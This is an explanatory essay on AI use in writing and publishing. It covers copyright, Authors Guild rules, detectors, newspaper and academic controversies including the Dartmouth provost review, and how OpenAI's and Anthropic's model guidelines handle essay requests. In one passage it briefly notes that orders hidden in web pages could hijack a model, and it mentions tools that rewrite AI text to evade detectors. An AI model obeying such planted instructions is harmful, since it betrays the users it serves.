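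Jane Friedman's *AI and Publishing*, a guide for writers, says that using AI to research, outline or edit your own work doesn't affect your copyright in it, and that you needn't disclose such use "in any legal sense". That is correct about copyright, but it doesn't excuse a student whose course bans AI outlines.

Copyright law includes one duty of honesty. People who register a work must exclude from their claim any AI-generated text beyond a trivial amount, and the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that knowingly hiding such text can be fraud on the Copyright Office. But this duty is to the Office, and it does little to inform people buying the book.

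### What the Authors Guild asks of writers

Publishers have a more direct interest in how an author wrote a book. Many contracts include the author's warranty that the manuscript is their own original work. A novelist who secretly includes pages of AI text may be breaching that warranty and selling the publisher text to which nobody holds the copyright.

The Guild added two sections to its advice to writers in 2026, one on these legal risks and another that sorts uses of AI by how much concern they raise. The advice discusses using AI for research or as a sounding board without giving up one's own voice and thinking. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Updated AI Best Practices for Writers* quotes the Guild as calling the advice "guidelines, not rules".

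An earlier version of the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* advises writers to rewrite AI-generated text in their own voice before using it. If an appreciable amount of AI-generated text, plot or characters ends up in the manuscript, they must tell the publisher and should tell readers. They don't have to disclose using AI for brainstorming or copyediting. A novelist who follows a detailed AI outline of the plot and characters should disclose it, even if they write every sentence.

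A contract can make such advice binding. Kill Zone Blog (2026) quotes a model clause from the Guild that requires authors to tell the publisher about any AI-generated text in the manuscript. The clause also limits that text to either a trivial amount or 5%, depending on which wording the two sides choose.

### A mark for books that people wrote

The Guild also licenses a "Human Authored" mark that authors can print on their books. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, sees the mark as protection against "AI-generated spam titles", according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. She also believes readers want books by humans.

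The terms of the Authors Guild's Human Authored certification originally let authors use AI for brainstorming and outlining. Literary Hub called these exceptions "a little disappointing", and authors complained to the Guild. The Guild conceded in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* that "outlining" could cover a detailed outline that replaces human creativity, and it removed both "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the terms. The definition now requires that humans wrote the text, except for a very small amount that AI may generate or modify.

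The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows spell-checkers that change single words, but having AI rewrite full sentences makes a manuscript ineligible for the Human Authored mark. AI may produce the index or suggest a title. It may help with outlining only at a very high level, and using it to develop the plot or characters "falls outside of the spirit" of the mark.

That last restriction is the hardest to enforce. The formal definition still mentions only text, so a novelist could use an AI-made plot, write every sentence themselves, and meet the definition while going against its intent. The Guild doesn't check manuscripts because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. It verifies authors' identities, has them sign an agreement, and can sue those who lie. It notes that publishers rely on signed warranties in much the same way.

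### One novel under four sets of rules

Amazon requires authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to tell it about any "AI-generated" text. Amazon counts text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the author then edited it substantially. Authors needn't disclose "AI-assisted" text, which they created themselves, using AI only for ideas or to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it.

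Suppose a novelist writes an 80,000-word book from a detailed AI-generated outline of the plot and characters. AI drafts chapter 3, and she rewrites it until none of the AI's sentences are left. She drafts chapter 9 herself, then has AI reword every sentence. She writes the rest of the text alone. The table applies each set of rules to this manuscript, and several of the entries are judgement calls.

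| Rules | Plot and characters from AI | Chapter 3: AI drafted, she rewrote | Chapter 9: she drafted, AI reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Covers her sentences, but not what AI invented | Covers her new wording | Covers her draft, but not the AI's wording |
| Authors Guild's advice | Tell the publisher and readers | Nothing to disclose if no AI text is left | Tell the publisher and readers |
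| Human Authored mark | Against its spirit | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Amazon | AI-assisted: no disclosure | AI-generated: disclose | AI-assisted: no disclosure |

Amazon's definition and the Guild's mark give conflicting results for both chapters, because the definition depends on who wrote the first version and the mark depends on whose words remain at the end. If chapter 9 has 4,000 words, it is exactly 5% of the book. Under the Guild's model clause, she could then include it if her contract set the 5% limit, but not if it allowed only a trivial amount.

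Amazon's rule also does little for readers. When the Guild last edited its earlier guidance, Amazon was not showing authors' disclosures to customers.

### A novel that Hachette withdrew

In March 2026 Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl*. According to WIRED's *AI Drafting My Stories?*, the book had apparently relied too heavily on a language model. The author denied using AI to write it and said that an acquaintance who had edited an earlier, self-published edition had used AI.

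If that is true, she didn't mean to mislead anyone, but the publisher still had a manuscript with text she hadn't written, which it might not be able to protect from copying. An author who warrants that a work is original can be responsible for what an editor did to it, so writers now have reason to ask whether their editors use AI.

Hachette's decision wasn't unique. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) reports that publishers have cancelled several books because they appeared to contain AI text. It also advises publishers on using detectors.

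A book can keep its reputation even if it contains AI text. After winning Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, the novelist Rie Qudan said that about 5% of her book had come word for word from ChatGPT. She had used it for the replies of a chatbot that her characters consult, and she kept the prize.

### What two magazines allow

Many newspapers and magazines have strict rules on AI because they want readers to believe what they print. *Quanta*, an American science magazine, does not publish stories "drafted or edited using AI tools" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Editorial Policy*, 2026). Its staff may use AI for other things, such as translation, but must treat the output like material from an unvetted source. *Quanta* labels any "substantial use", a term it admits isn't specific, and asks contributors to tell their editors about any use. Writers and editors remain responsible for everything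 it publishes.

In October 2026, *Current Affairs*, a left-wing American magazine, put restrictions on AI into its contract with the staff union. Its journalists have to produce text and illustrations without AI, but may use it for other parts of the job (Werdmuller, 2026, *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*). The editor, Nathan J. Robinson, said he wants technology to help workers, not replace them, and doesn't want to give readers something that only looks like a person's genuine thoughts.

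The two magazines have similar rules about who writes their articles, but *Quanta* can revise its policy at any time and plans to reassess it regularly. *Current Affairs*' rule is also a promise to its staff and would protect their jobs even if readers stopped caring who wrote the articles.

*Quanta*'s ban on AI editing is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it could rule out a grammar checker that runs on a language model. A newspaper had a similar difficulty with a column that its author had already written.

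### The professor who had AI shorten his column

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* published a column by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, criticising Donald Trump's tariffs. Readers complained in the comments that it was obviously AI text, and one called it "pure AI written slop". Three days later, the paper explained in a note at the top that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it, and that the paper's code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process" (Mediaite, *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article*).

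Drezner (2026) writes in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* that Hausmann had been developing the column's main idea for more than twenty years. Drezner, an academic dean, considers the breach of the newspaper's rules clearly unethical, but is less sure how serious it was. He quotes Ren LaForme of Poynter, a journalism institute, who asked how using AI to condense a column differs from using it to tighten a sentence or cut 200 words.

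In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Richard Tofel (2026) doubts that the rule makes sense. He points out that Microsoft Word has long flagged some of its users' sentences, and asks whether following its suggestions should have been forbidden too. He would replace bans with disclosure. If AI composed an article, he would include it in the byline, as in "By Susie Smith and Claude", and he would treat human ghostwriters the same way. He thinks writers should disclose substantive editing, including cuts that change what the piece conveys, but needn't disclose copyediting or condensing done only to save space.

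Hausmann may have had nothing to disclose under these rules. But the distinction is hard to apply, because a cut made for space can also change a claim. The writer may not notice the change, and an editor can't detect it from the short version alone. The *Financial Times* could ask for the longer draft and compare the two, but it may not have time to do that for every column. A flat ban is easier to explain to contributors, and if they obey it, readers know that people chose the words.

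That is a reasonable defence of the ban, but it doesn't make Hausmann's offence substitution. Although he broke a binding rule, the argument was still his. The readers who complained did so for a different reason. They had expected to read an economist's prose and thought a machine had written it.

### The editor who defended an AI-assisted column

About ten days later, the *Wall Street Journal* published a column in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacked the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he had once mentored. Readers again suspected AI use, and Druckenmiller readily confirmed it. He told the news site NOTUS that he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason he uses a calculator for maths. "My name is on the piece," he added. "It's my message."

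Paul Gigot, who runs *The Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages, defended the column. In a statement reported in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Dupré, 2026), he called AI a "fact of modern life" that people will use for research, grammar and editing. He argued that the column didn't need a label because it reflected Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion", and he dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors". *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the paper's reporters and their union were worried about the precedent.

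Drezner points out that the *Financial Times* rebuked Hausmann, who apparently used AI only to shorten his own draft, while the *Journal* defended Druckenmiller, who used it to help write one. The comparison is a little unfair to the *Financial Times*, because Hausmann broke its rule and Druckenmiller doesn't seem to have broken one. Although Tofel is interested in bylines, he treats opinion columns as a special case and thinks the *Journal* was mostly right.

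Gigot's test suits this column. The column's news was that Bessent's own mentor had turned against his policy, and readers could rely on that whoever chose the words, as they could with a president's speech. The test works less well for an unknown contributor, whose column is worth printing only if the reasoning is good, and who will get the credit for that reasoning. It also doesn't explain why readers shouldn't be told how the column was written. Druckenmiller's opinion would have been just as genuine with a one-line note, though some readers might have trusted him less.

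### Property, a market and trust

Each set of rules would treat Hausmann's column differently. Copyright law protects property, so he would keep the rights to his long draft and to any of its wording that survived the cuts, whether or not he told anyone about the AI. The Guild's mark protects a market for human writing. If the column were a book, it would probably be ineligible for it because AI had rewritten full sentences, even though all the ideas were his. The *Financial Times* was protecting its readers' trust that the people named on its columns had written them.

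## How can anyone tell how much of a text AI wrote?

The *Financial Times* readers who suspected that AI had worked on Hausmann's column were right, but most people are poor at spotting AI text. In an experiment described in SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), Suvanto and colleagues cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about a hundred words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. They then showed 119 people pairs of excerpts, one by a novelist and one by the AI, and gave them 90 seconds to tell which was which. People were right in 297 of 595 attempts, which is no better than guessing.

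A *detector* is software that estimates from the text alone whether AI wrote or edited it. The detectors Suvanto and colleagues trained were right 93 to 98% of the time on excerpts like these. The alternative is a *process record*, which is evidence of how someone made the text, such as drafts, version history, keystroke logs or chat logs.

### How a detector reaches its score

To build a detector, developers collect many texts by people and by AI, then train a program to tell them apart. The most accurate detector in the detective-novel experiment uses only single words. Training gives each word a weight, depending on whether it appeared more often in the novelists' excerpts or in the AI's. The program adds up the weights of the words in a new excerpt and classes it as AI text if the total passes a cutoff. GPT-4.1 often changed a novelist's "said" to "remarked" or "responded", and "cried"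 to "exclaimed". One such word is weak evidence, but even a short excerpt can contain several.

The program had trained on excerpts from the same novels and on rewrites by the same AI model. It would probably make more mistakes with a new thriller or a different model.

Pangram, the detector that many agents and publishers use, is a neural network. Its makers train it on human and AI-generated text, according to *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026), an investigation by Dartmouth College's student newspaper, The Dartmouth. The network learns which patterns to use from these examples, so nobody can simply list the words behind a score. It rates a long text in pieces. Friedman's *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026) gives the example of a chapter in which Pangram might class the first seven paragraphs as human, the next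 18 as AI and the last as human again. A result of "96% AI-written" is therefore an estimate of how much of the text is AI's, not the probability that AI was involved.

Some detectors are much worse than others. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles through five detectors. It had published all ten by 2022, before AI writing tools were widely available, so a perfect detector would score every article as 0% AI-written.

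| Detector | Scores for the ten articles | Articles scored above 50% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0 |
| Originality.ai | 0–1% | 0 |
| Grammarly | 0–9% | 0 |
| ZeroGPT | 5–76% | 4 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71–100% | 10 |

This is enough to rule out Sidekicker.ai, but ten articles are too few to show that a detector is safe. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still clear all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The articles had also been online for years, so some developers may have used them in training. A University of Chicago audit in October 2025 is better evidence for Pangram. It found a "near-zero error rate", according to The Dartmouth.

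Three of the five detectors made few mistakes on the Guild's own articles, which are polished prose. This is evidence against the Guild's claim that detectors can't distinguish skilled human writing from machine writing because language models were trained on polished human prose. That training may still explain some false alarms.

### Why AI editing is harder to detect

In the most common case, a person writes a draft and AI edits it. Neither the Guild's test nor a simple choice between "human" and "AI" covers this. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares texts that AI wrote outright with human texts that AI edited, and finds that only the AI-written texts share a consistent style. This makes sense, because an edited text keeps much of the writer's style, and what changes depends on the draft and on what the writer asked for.

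AI-edited texts still contain clues. In the same study, "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was about 21 times as common. But a person can write "notably" without AI, and a light edit may leave few such clues.

The detector EditLens scores how much AI editing a text contains. In the EditLens study, a score below 0.16 counted as human, a score from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and anything higher as AI-generated. Two essays that score 0.62 and 0.64 are therefore in different classes, although AI may have done almost the same amount of work on both. A teacher who punished only one of the two students would be relying on a difference too small to mean much.

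A single score also doesn't show how the editing was distributed. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that scores each word, then estimates how much of the text AI edited (the *scope*) and how heavily it edited those parts (the *intensity*). Multiplying the two gives the overall amount of editing. Suppose AI rewrites the last fifth of one essay almost completely, for a scope of 0.2 and an intensity of 0.9, and makes small changes nearly everywhere in another, for a scope of 0.9 and an intensity of 0.2. Both come to 0.18. If the rewritten fifth contains the main argument, a teacher has much more reason to ask about the first essay.

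MixDetect's overall scores closely match those of EditLens, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 for two versions of the system. Two detectors that agree can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. The score hardly changed when one person edited another's writing, which is more reassuring because a novelist shouldn't be suspected of using AI when a human editor has made heavy changes.

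The score rises when AI edits a text further and falls when a person edits AI text. A human draft that AI revised and an AI draft that a person revised could therefore get the same score. That makes the score hard to use in applying Amazon's rule, which depends on who wrote the first version.

Software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection makes detectors even less effective. According to Higher Ed Dive, MIT's committee on AI in teaching warned of an "arms race" that "in the end serves no one".

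### How many honest writers a small error rate would flag

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. Its detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 AI essays and 90 human-written ones, so one in eleven flagged students was flagged wrongly.

If AI had written only 100 of the essays, the detector would be just as accurate, but it would flag 90 AI essays and 99 human-written ones, so most of the accused students would be innocent. The chance that a flagged student cheated depends on how common cheating is, which the university doesn't know.

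A much lower error rate solves most of this problem. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest essay in 10,000, the university could expect about one false accusation in either case. So it matters a lot whether Pangram's error rate is close to zero for the kind of writing being checked, including work by students writing in a second language.

### What a detector can't show

Even a perfect detector couldn't settle the main questions about authorship because its score, like any percentage of AI text, measures wording and not ideas. In the detective-novel experiment, AI rewrote thousands of excerpts from stories that Christie or Sayers invented. A detector that labels those excerpts as AI is right about the wording but can't identify who came up with the plot. The information-theory measure of human contribution, which random codes could inflate, has a similar weakness.

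A detector also can't determine whether a rule allowed the help. It would give the city official's memo and the student's exam essay the same score if they matched word for word. It can't identify who used the AI either, which was the point in dispute over the novel *Shy Girl*.

People can interpret the same AI-detection score differently. Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", one of the five winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, scored 100% AI-generated on Pangram after readers raised suspicions. The prize's organisers and *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it, pointing out that detectors are imperfect.

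### What the Authors Guild tells publishers

In October 2026 the Authors Guild published advice to publishers on detectors and undisclosed AI use. The advice starts from a fear the Guild considers common among authors, that an editor, a reader or an imperfect detector will wrongly accuse them. The Guild also asks authors to be transparent about their use of AI.

The Guild had made more specific demands when it published its detector test earlier in the year. It said publishers should never rely on detectors alone, and should explain their method, track their tools' current accuracy, and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. It also argued that a publisher materially breaches a contract by canceling it solely because of an accusation or a detector's score.

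This is good advice even for publishers with an accurate detector, because a score doesn't show how the author used AI or whether the contract permitted it. But a chance to defend yourself only helps if some evidence could clear you, and authors have had trouble finding any.

### Drafts, keystrokes, chats and questions

In November 2026 a romance novelist's agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram, an AI detector, even though she had shown 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Many writers were outraged that a score could outweigh her drafts and notes.

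Friedman thinks notes and drafts prove little about how much of a text AI wrote. A writer with a stalled novel can give all their notes and drafts to an AI system and ask it to fix a plot hole, improve the ending or adjust the pacing. The notes are genuine, and they help the AI produce a better book. Eleven drafts show that the novel went through eleven stages, but AI could have contributed to each one.

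Drafts can count against a writer. The novelist Thélyson Orélien, whose book was longlisted for France's Prix Goncourt, faced accusations of using AI. His Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early drafts of the manuscript.

These cases show that it is easier to prove that someone used AI than to prove that they didn't. One chat in which a writer asks for a chapter is strong evidence of AI use, but even many drafts that show no sign of AI can't rule out a chat on another account. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

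| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | When each passage appeared and how it changed | Where a passage came from before it reached the document | Moderate: abandoned drafts and working hours |
| Keystroke log | Whether someone typed a passage, pasted it or kept correcting it | Whether they were composing or copying | High: every deleted sentence and pause |
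| Chat log | What the writer asked for and what the AI returned | Other accounts, deleted chats and ideas from elsewhere | High: possibly health, family or confidential work |
| Oral questioning | Whether the writer understands the text and can defend it | Who wrote it | Low, but hard on people who are anxious or have trouble speaking |

A continuous version history is better evidence than a set of saved drafts, because it can show an argument developing over several days. Friedman advises writers against going out of their way to create a record, since suspicious publishers won't find it convincing. Teachers are in a stronger position than publishers, because they can tell every student in advance to write on a platform that keeps the history, as MIT's committee suggests.

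Keystroke logs add some detail about how the text reached the page, but they involve watching someone think. If a student types an angry sentence about the teacher and deletes it, anyone who reads the log can still see it. The log also can't identify a student who got their argument from a chatbot the night before.

Chat logs are the most informative of these records about what AI contributed, but they are also the easiest to show selectively, since only the writer may know how many chatbot accounts there are. Oral questioning works best when the person relying on the text cares whether the writer understands it. It works much less well for a novel, since someone could discuss the plot intelligently without having written the sentences.

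Jerry Falade's case shows why it matters to examine a writer's records early. Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, had a two-book deal with Macmillan reported at $2.4 million. In July 2026 his agents withdrew his crime novel. They had discussed AI use with him earlier and hadn't run a detector because they found his explanation credible. They said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them, and that parts of his account had changed. Falade says he used a model for research but denies writing the book with AI. He cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages, and complained that when the rumours began "no one asked me anything". His agents withdrew the novel because they couldn't establish how he had written it, not because they had concluded that AI wrote it, but readers can't tell this from the withdrawal alone.

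### Dartmouth's review of its provost

A review at Dartmouth College had better records. Dartmouth's provost, Santiago Schnell, published a column in the *Washington Post* in August 2026 arguing that degrees should distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. Semafor ran recent newspaper columns through the AI detector Pangram, which rated Schnell's as 100% AI-written.

The Dartmouth then checked his other writing and found a median of 96% for his publications in 2026. His writing from before ChatGPT's release was classified as human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). This makes it less likely that Pangram flagged his work only because of his natural style.

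Schnell told Semafor that he had written the column from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT "to refine a few arguments" and check the grammar (quoted in Palmer, 2026, *Dartmouth Provost's "AI Dependency" Sparks Backlash*). He called the 100% figure inaccurate and said that AI tools don't substitute for his "research, intellectual judgment or authorship".

Pangram and Schnell could both be partly right, and a detector alone could not settle the matter. If Schnell wrote a draft and ChatGPT reworded all of it, the ideas could be his while nearly all the wording was ChatGPT's. But that would be much more than refining a few arguments.

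In late September Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock, appointed a committee of five, with a computer scientist and former provost in the chair. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) lists the four questions she asked about his writing since he joined Dartmouth in July 2025:

- Did he meet his publishers' rules on using and disclosing AI?
- How did he use it?
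- Was he honest about it?
- Would his use violate Dartmouth policy?

The committee decided whether and how much he had used AI by reading logs from his Dartmouth account with the AI model Claude and his own messages about his AI use. Detector results had prompted the case, but the committee used neither Pangram nor any other AI tool to make this decision, and none of its findings depended on the detectors' accuracy.

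The most detailed evidence concerns a paper on chemical kinetics that Schnell published alone in the journal *ChemSystemsChem*. He asked Claude to act as a reviewer and write a report on the paper, which is feedback much like what a colleague might offer. He also gave it the paper's files with the request "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo" (the paper's code). He asked for changes to a figure and had Claude check a reply to the reviewers that ChatGPT had written. The committee concluded that he had used Claude to substantially edit the manuscript, fix errors in the code and generate figures.

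The journal required authors to disclose AI use of this kind, but Schnell had disclosed nothing. He told Beilock that he had relied on instructions from before 2025, which the publisher had since updated. He thought the new ones covered only using AI to develop a paper, make substantive edits or translate. "This wasn't the case," he wrote, though he conceded that disclosing would have been best. The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. In October, Schnell wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT for language, code review and consistency checks, but he didn't mention Claude.

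The committee also found that he had failed to disclose his use of AI in the *Post* column, in "clear violation" of the newspaper's stated policy. He had already told Semafor that he used ChatGPT on the column.

The evidence had large gaps. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth, and the committee examined only those where it could readily establish what he had done and which rule applied, so we can't use its findings to estimate how much of his work involved AI. He handed over his laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts, and he didn't meet the committee at the time it asked or suggest another. The committee acknowledged that he might have had information that would have changed its understanding of the facts.

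The review's procedure is also open to criticism. The committee had about a month, and it judged Schnell against Dartmouth's conduct policies without following the procedures for handling complaints under them. It recommended no discipline. According to Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (2026), Schnell resigned the day after the committee reported, less than two weeks before a planned no-confidence vote. He referred the Associated Press's questions to his attorneys. Beilock wrote in Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that leaving was Schnell's decision.

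The main findings rest on different grounds:

| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| He used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing | Contribution: what AI did to the manuscript, according to the Claude logs |
| He broke the journal's rule | Disclosure, although the rule applied only because AI had contributed enough |
| He broke the *Post*'s policy | Disclosure |
| He "was not forthcoming" about his AI use | Candour |
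| He fell short of Dartmouth's standards of conduct | Apparently a combination of these |

In its summary, the committee didn't conclude that AI had supplied Schnell's ideas or that he wasn't the author. His defence was mostly about authorship, so it could be entirely true and still not answer the findings on disclosure. He could have met the journal's rule by adding a few accurate sentences about Claude and ChatGPT to the chemistry paper and changing nothing else.

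Hendershott (2026), in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, calls Schnell a scapegoat and insists that outsourcing thought is different from refining expression. In an *Inside Higher Ed* survey, 65% of provosts said they use AI to draft messages to staff or students. Hendershott's distinction matters for deciding whether Schnell was the author, but it doesn't excuse him from a rule that required disclosure of substantial editing. Dartmouth College's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework* require students to acknowledge AI use even in courses that permit it, and many students objected that their provost had not done the same.

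## What do AI companies tell their assistants to do, and what do the assistants do?

When Schnell asked Claude to correct the files of his chemistry paper, Claude edited them. The journal's disclosure rule applied to Schnell, not to Claude. AI companies publish two kinds of document relevant to requests like his, each with a different purpose.

A *usage policy* sets rules for customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. A *behaviour document* describes how the company wants its model to respond, and the company trains the model to match it. OpenAI calls its behaviour document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

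An AI company's rules for its users needn't match its guidelines for its model. The company can forbid students to cheat without training the model to refuse requests for essays, just as a car-hire firm forbids speeding but rents out cars that can break the speed limit.

### What OpenAI forbids its users to do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban any use of its services for "academic dishonesty". They list it with fraud, spam and impersonation, among uses that deceive people or interfere with their education.

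OpenAI's policy bans academic dishonesty without defining it, so the meaning has to come from the rules of the user's course. Breaking one of those rules doesn't seem to be enough to violate the ban, which may not cover a student who never read the rules.

The policy's ban on "deceit" would cover some cases of plagiarism or passing off AI text as human writing, though the policy doesn't specifically mention either. A novelist deceives her publisher if she says a manuscript contains no AI text when she knows it does, but the city official with the polished memo isn't deceiving anyone. Druckenmiller's newspaper column is harder to classify, because many readers assumed he had written it unaided, but he admitted using AI as soon as someone asked. OpenAI also warns users that its rules don't replace their professional duties, so a scientist can't defend an undisclosed edit on the grounds that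 OpenAI allowed it.

The policy also bars users from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and OpenAI includes submissions among those actions and education among those areas. This arguably covers an AI agent that hands in a final-year essay the student has never read, though OpenAI was probably thinking of cases such as a university letting software decide admissions.

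OpenAI monitors how people use its services and lets them appeal if it penalises them. Academic dishonesty must be one of the harder offences to catch by monitoring, because an official and a student can send exactly the same request, and OpenAI usually can't see the rule that makes the student's use dishonest.

OpenAI leaves much of the work to teachers. Its help page *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* says that handing in undisclosed AI work may break the company's terms of use. Oddly, the page then cites the terms that set a minimum age of 13 and require parental permission under 18, not the ban on academic dishonesty.

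The page advises against relying on detectors. One that OpenAI tried to build labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and showed signs that it could be unfair to students who had learned English as a second language. OpenAI also says such tools "cannot" accurately identify AI text, which is hard to reconcile with the University of Chicago's audit of Pangram. Its warning against asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay is sounder, because the model cannot determine this and may make up an answer.

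OpenAI suggests that teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations. A teacher could then see whether a student asked ChatGPT to criticize a paragraph or to write a new one. But the student decides which conversations to share.

### Why a teacher's ban has no authority over the model

OpenAI wants its models to rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer edition, set out five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

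1. *Root* rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. *System* rules also come from OpenAI, but can vary with the product or the user's age.
3. *Developer* instructions come from a business that builds its own app on the model.
4. *User* instructions come from the person typing.
5. *Guidelines* are defaults that the context alone can override. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

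In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared this edition with the one OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

The 2025 rules don't list universities among the parties with authority to instruct the model. Suppose a student gives ChatGPT an assignment sheet that contains the sentence "Do not use AI for this essay" and asks for the essay. The sentence has no authority if it is quoted in the student's message, or if it is in a web page or file that the model opens with its tools. If the student pastes it without marking it as a quotation, it might count as the student's own instruction, but the student could cancel it with a later message.

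OpenAI has a good reason for this arrangement. If a model obeyed every instruction it came across, anyone could take control of it by hiding orders in a web page. As a side effect, teachers can't give the model orders through an assignment sheet, though a sensible assistant might still take the sheet into account as evidence about the student's situation.

The student's request does have authority. The 2025 edition required the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories where it had to refuse or give a safer answer. Root rules mostly concern things like catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. A student who breaks a course rule usually isn't breaking the law, but OpenAI could be if it helps, since England's law against essay mills might cover chatbots. If it does, the root rule about the law might apply.

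In March 2026, OpenAI said it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on what the company thinks is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Coursework illustrates the difficulty, since a model trained to refuse to write essays would also turn away students whose teachers had told them to use AI.

### What changed in October 2026

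OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

Two of the new defaults could affect coursework. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes them as supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", and following relevant social norms. To support human agency, a model might explain how to build an argument before offering to write one. It might also count a course's ban on AI as a relevant social norm, even though the ban isn't an instruction it has to obey.

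Users can probably override both. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A student who says plainly that they want a finished essay rather than a lesson has presumably changed the default.

Human agency is also an ambiguous guide here, since it covers both the ability to write an essay and the freedom not to. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret sending it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have already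 made.

For an essay, this would let an assistant mention that the exam will test the same skill without AI. Some of the Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot might have welcomed that advice. If the student still wants the essay, the decision is theirs. But this concerns only the student's own interests. The teacher who receives the essay doesn't know how the student wrote it, whereas the recipient of the angry email will at least know that it is angry.

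Mowshowitz approves of much of the new edition. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning every principle leads to the same conclusion. Such examples don't teach the model or a reader what to do when the principles conflict.

If a student asks a model to forge a letter from a teacher giving permission to use AI, honesty, harm and social norms are all reasons to refuse, so it doesn't matter which counts most. It does matter when a student whose course allows "editing" but bans "AI-generated text" asks the model to reword a whole page. Faithfulness to the student's intent is a reason to reword it, while social norms may be a reason not to, so the model needs guidance on how much weight to give each. Most disputes about AI and authorship are about cases like the second one, though easy cases can help explain what a principle means.

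### What Anthropic tells Claude about essays

Anthropic published its current approach, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer good judgement to strict rules in most situations, partly because they think narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. In their example, training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about that person. A rule against helping with anything that looks like homework could similarly make Claude suspicious of everyone who asks for help with an essay.

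The constitution gives the example of a user who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay. The user "likely doesn't want radical changes", so Claude would be interpreting the request too liberally if it made substantial edits to the content. In another example, Claude is fixing one bug in a program and notices others, which it should point out but not necessarily fix. An assistant that treated essays the same way would smooth the transitions and point out a weak argument, but leave the writer to replace it.

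This is close to what IPEd lets a human editor do to a thesis, but the reasons differ. Anthropic wants Claude to limit its edits because the user probably didn't ask for new content, while IPEd wants editors to limit theirs because the examiners are assessing the student's own content. If the student asks for changes to the argument too, Anthropic's reason no longer applies, but IPEd's still does.

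Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to look beyond the immediate request to the person's final goals and long-term wellbeing. They accept a person's reliance on Claude if that person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

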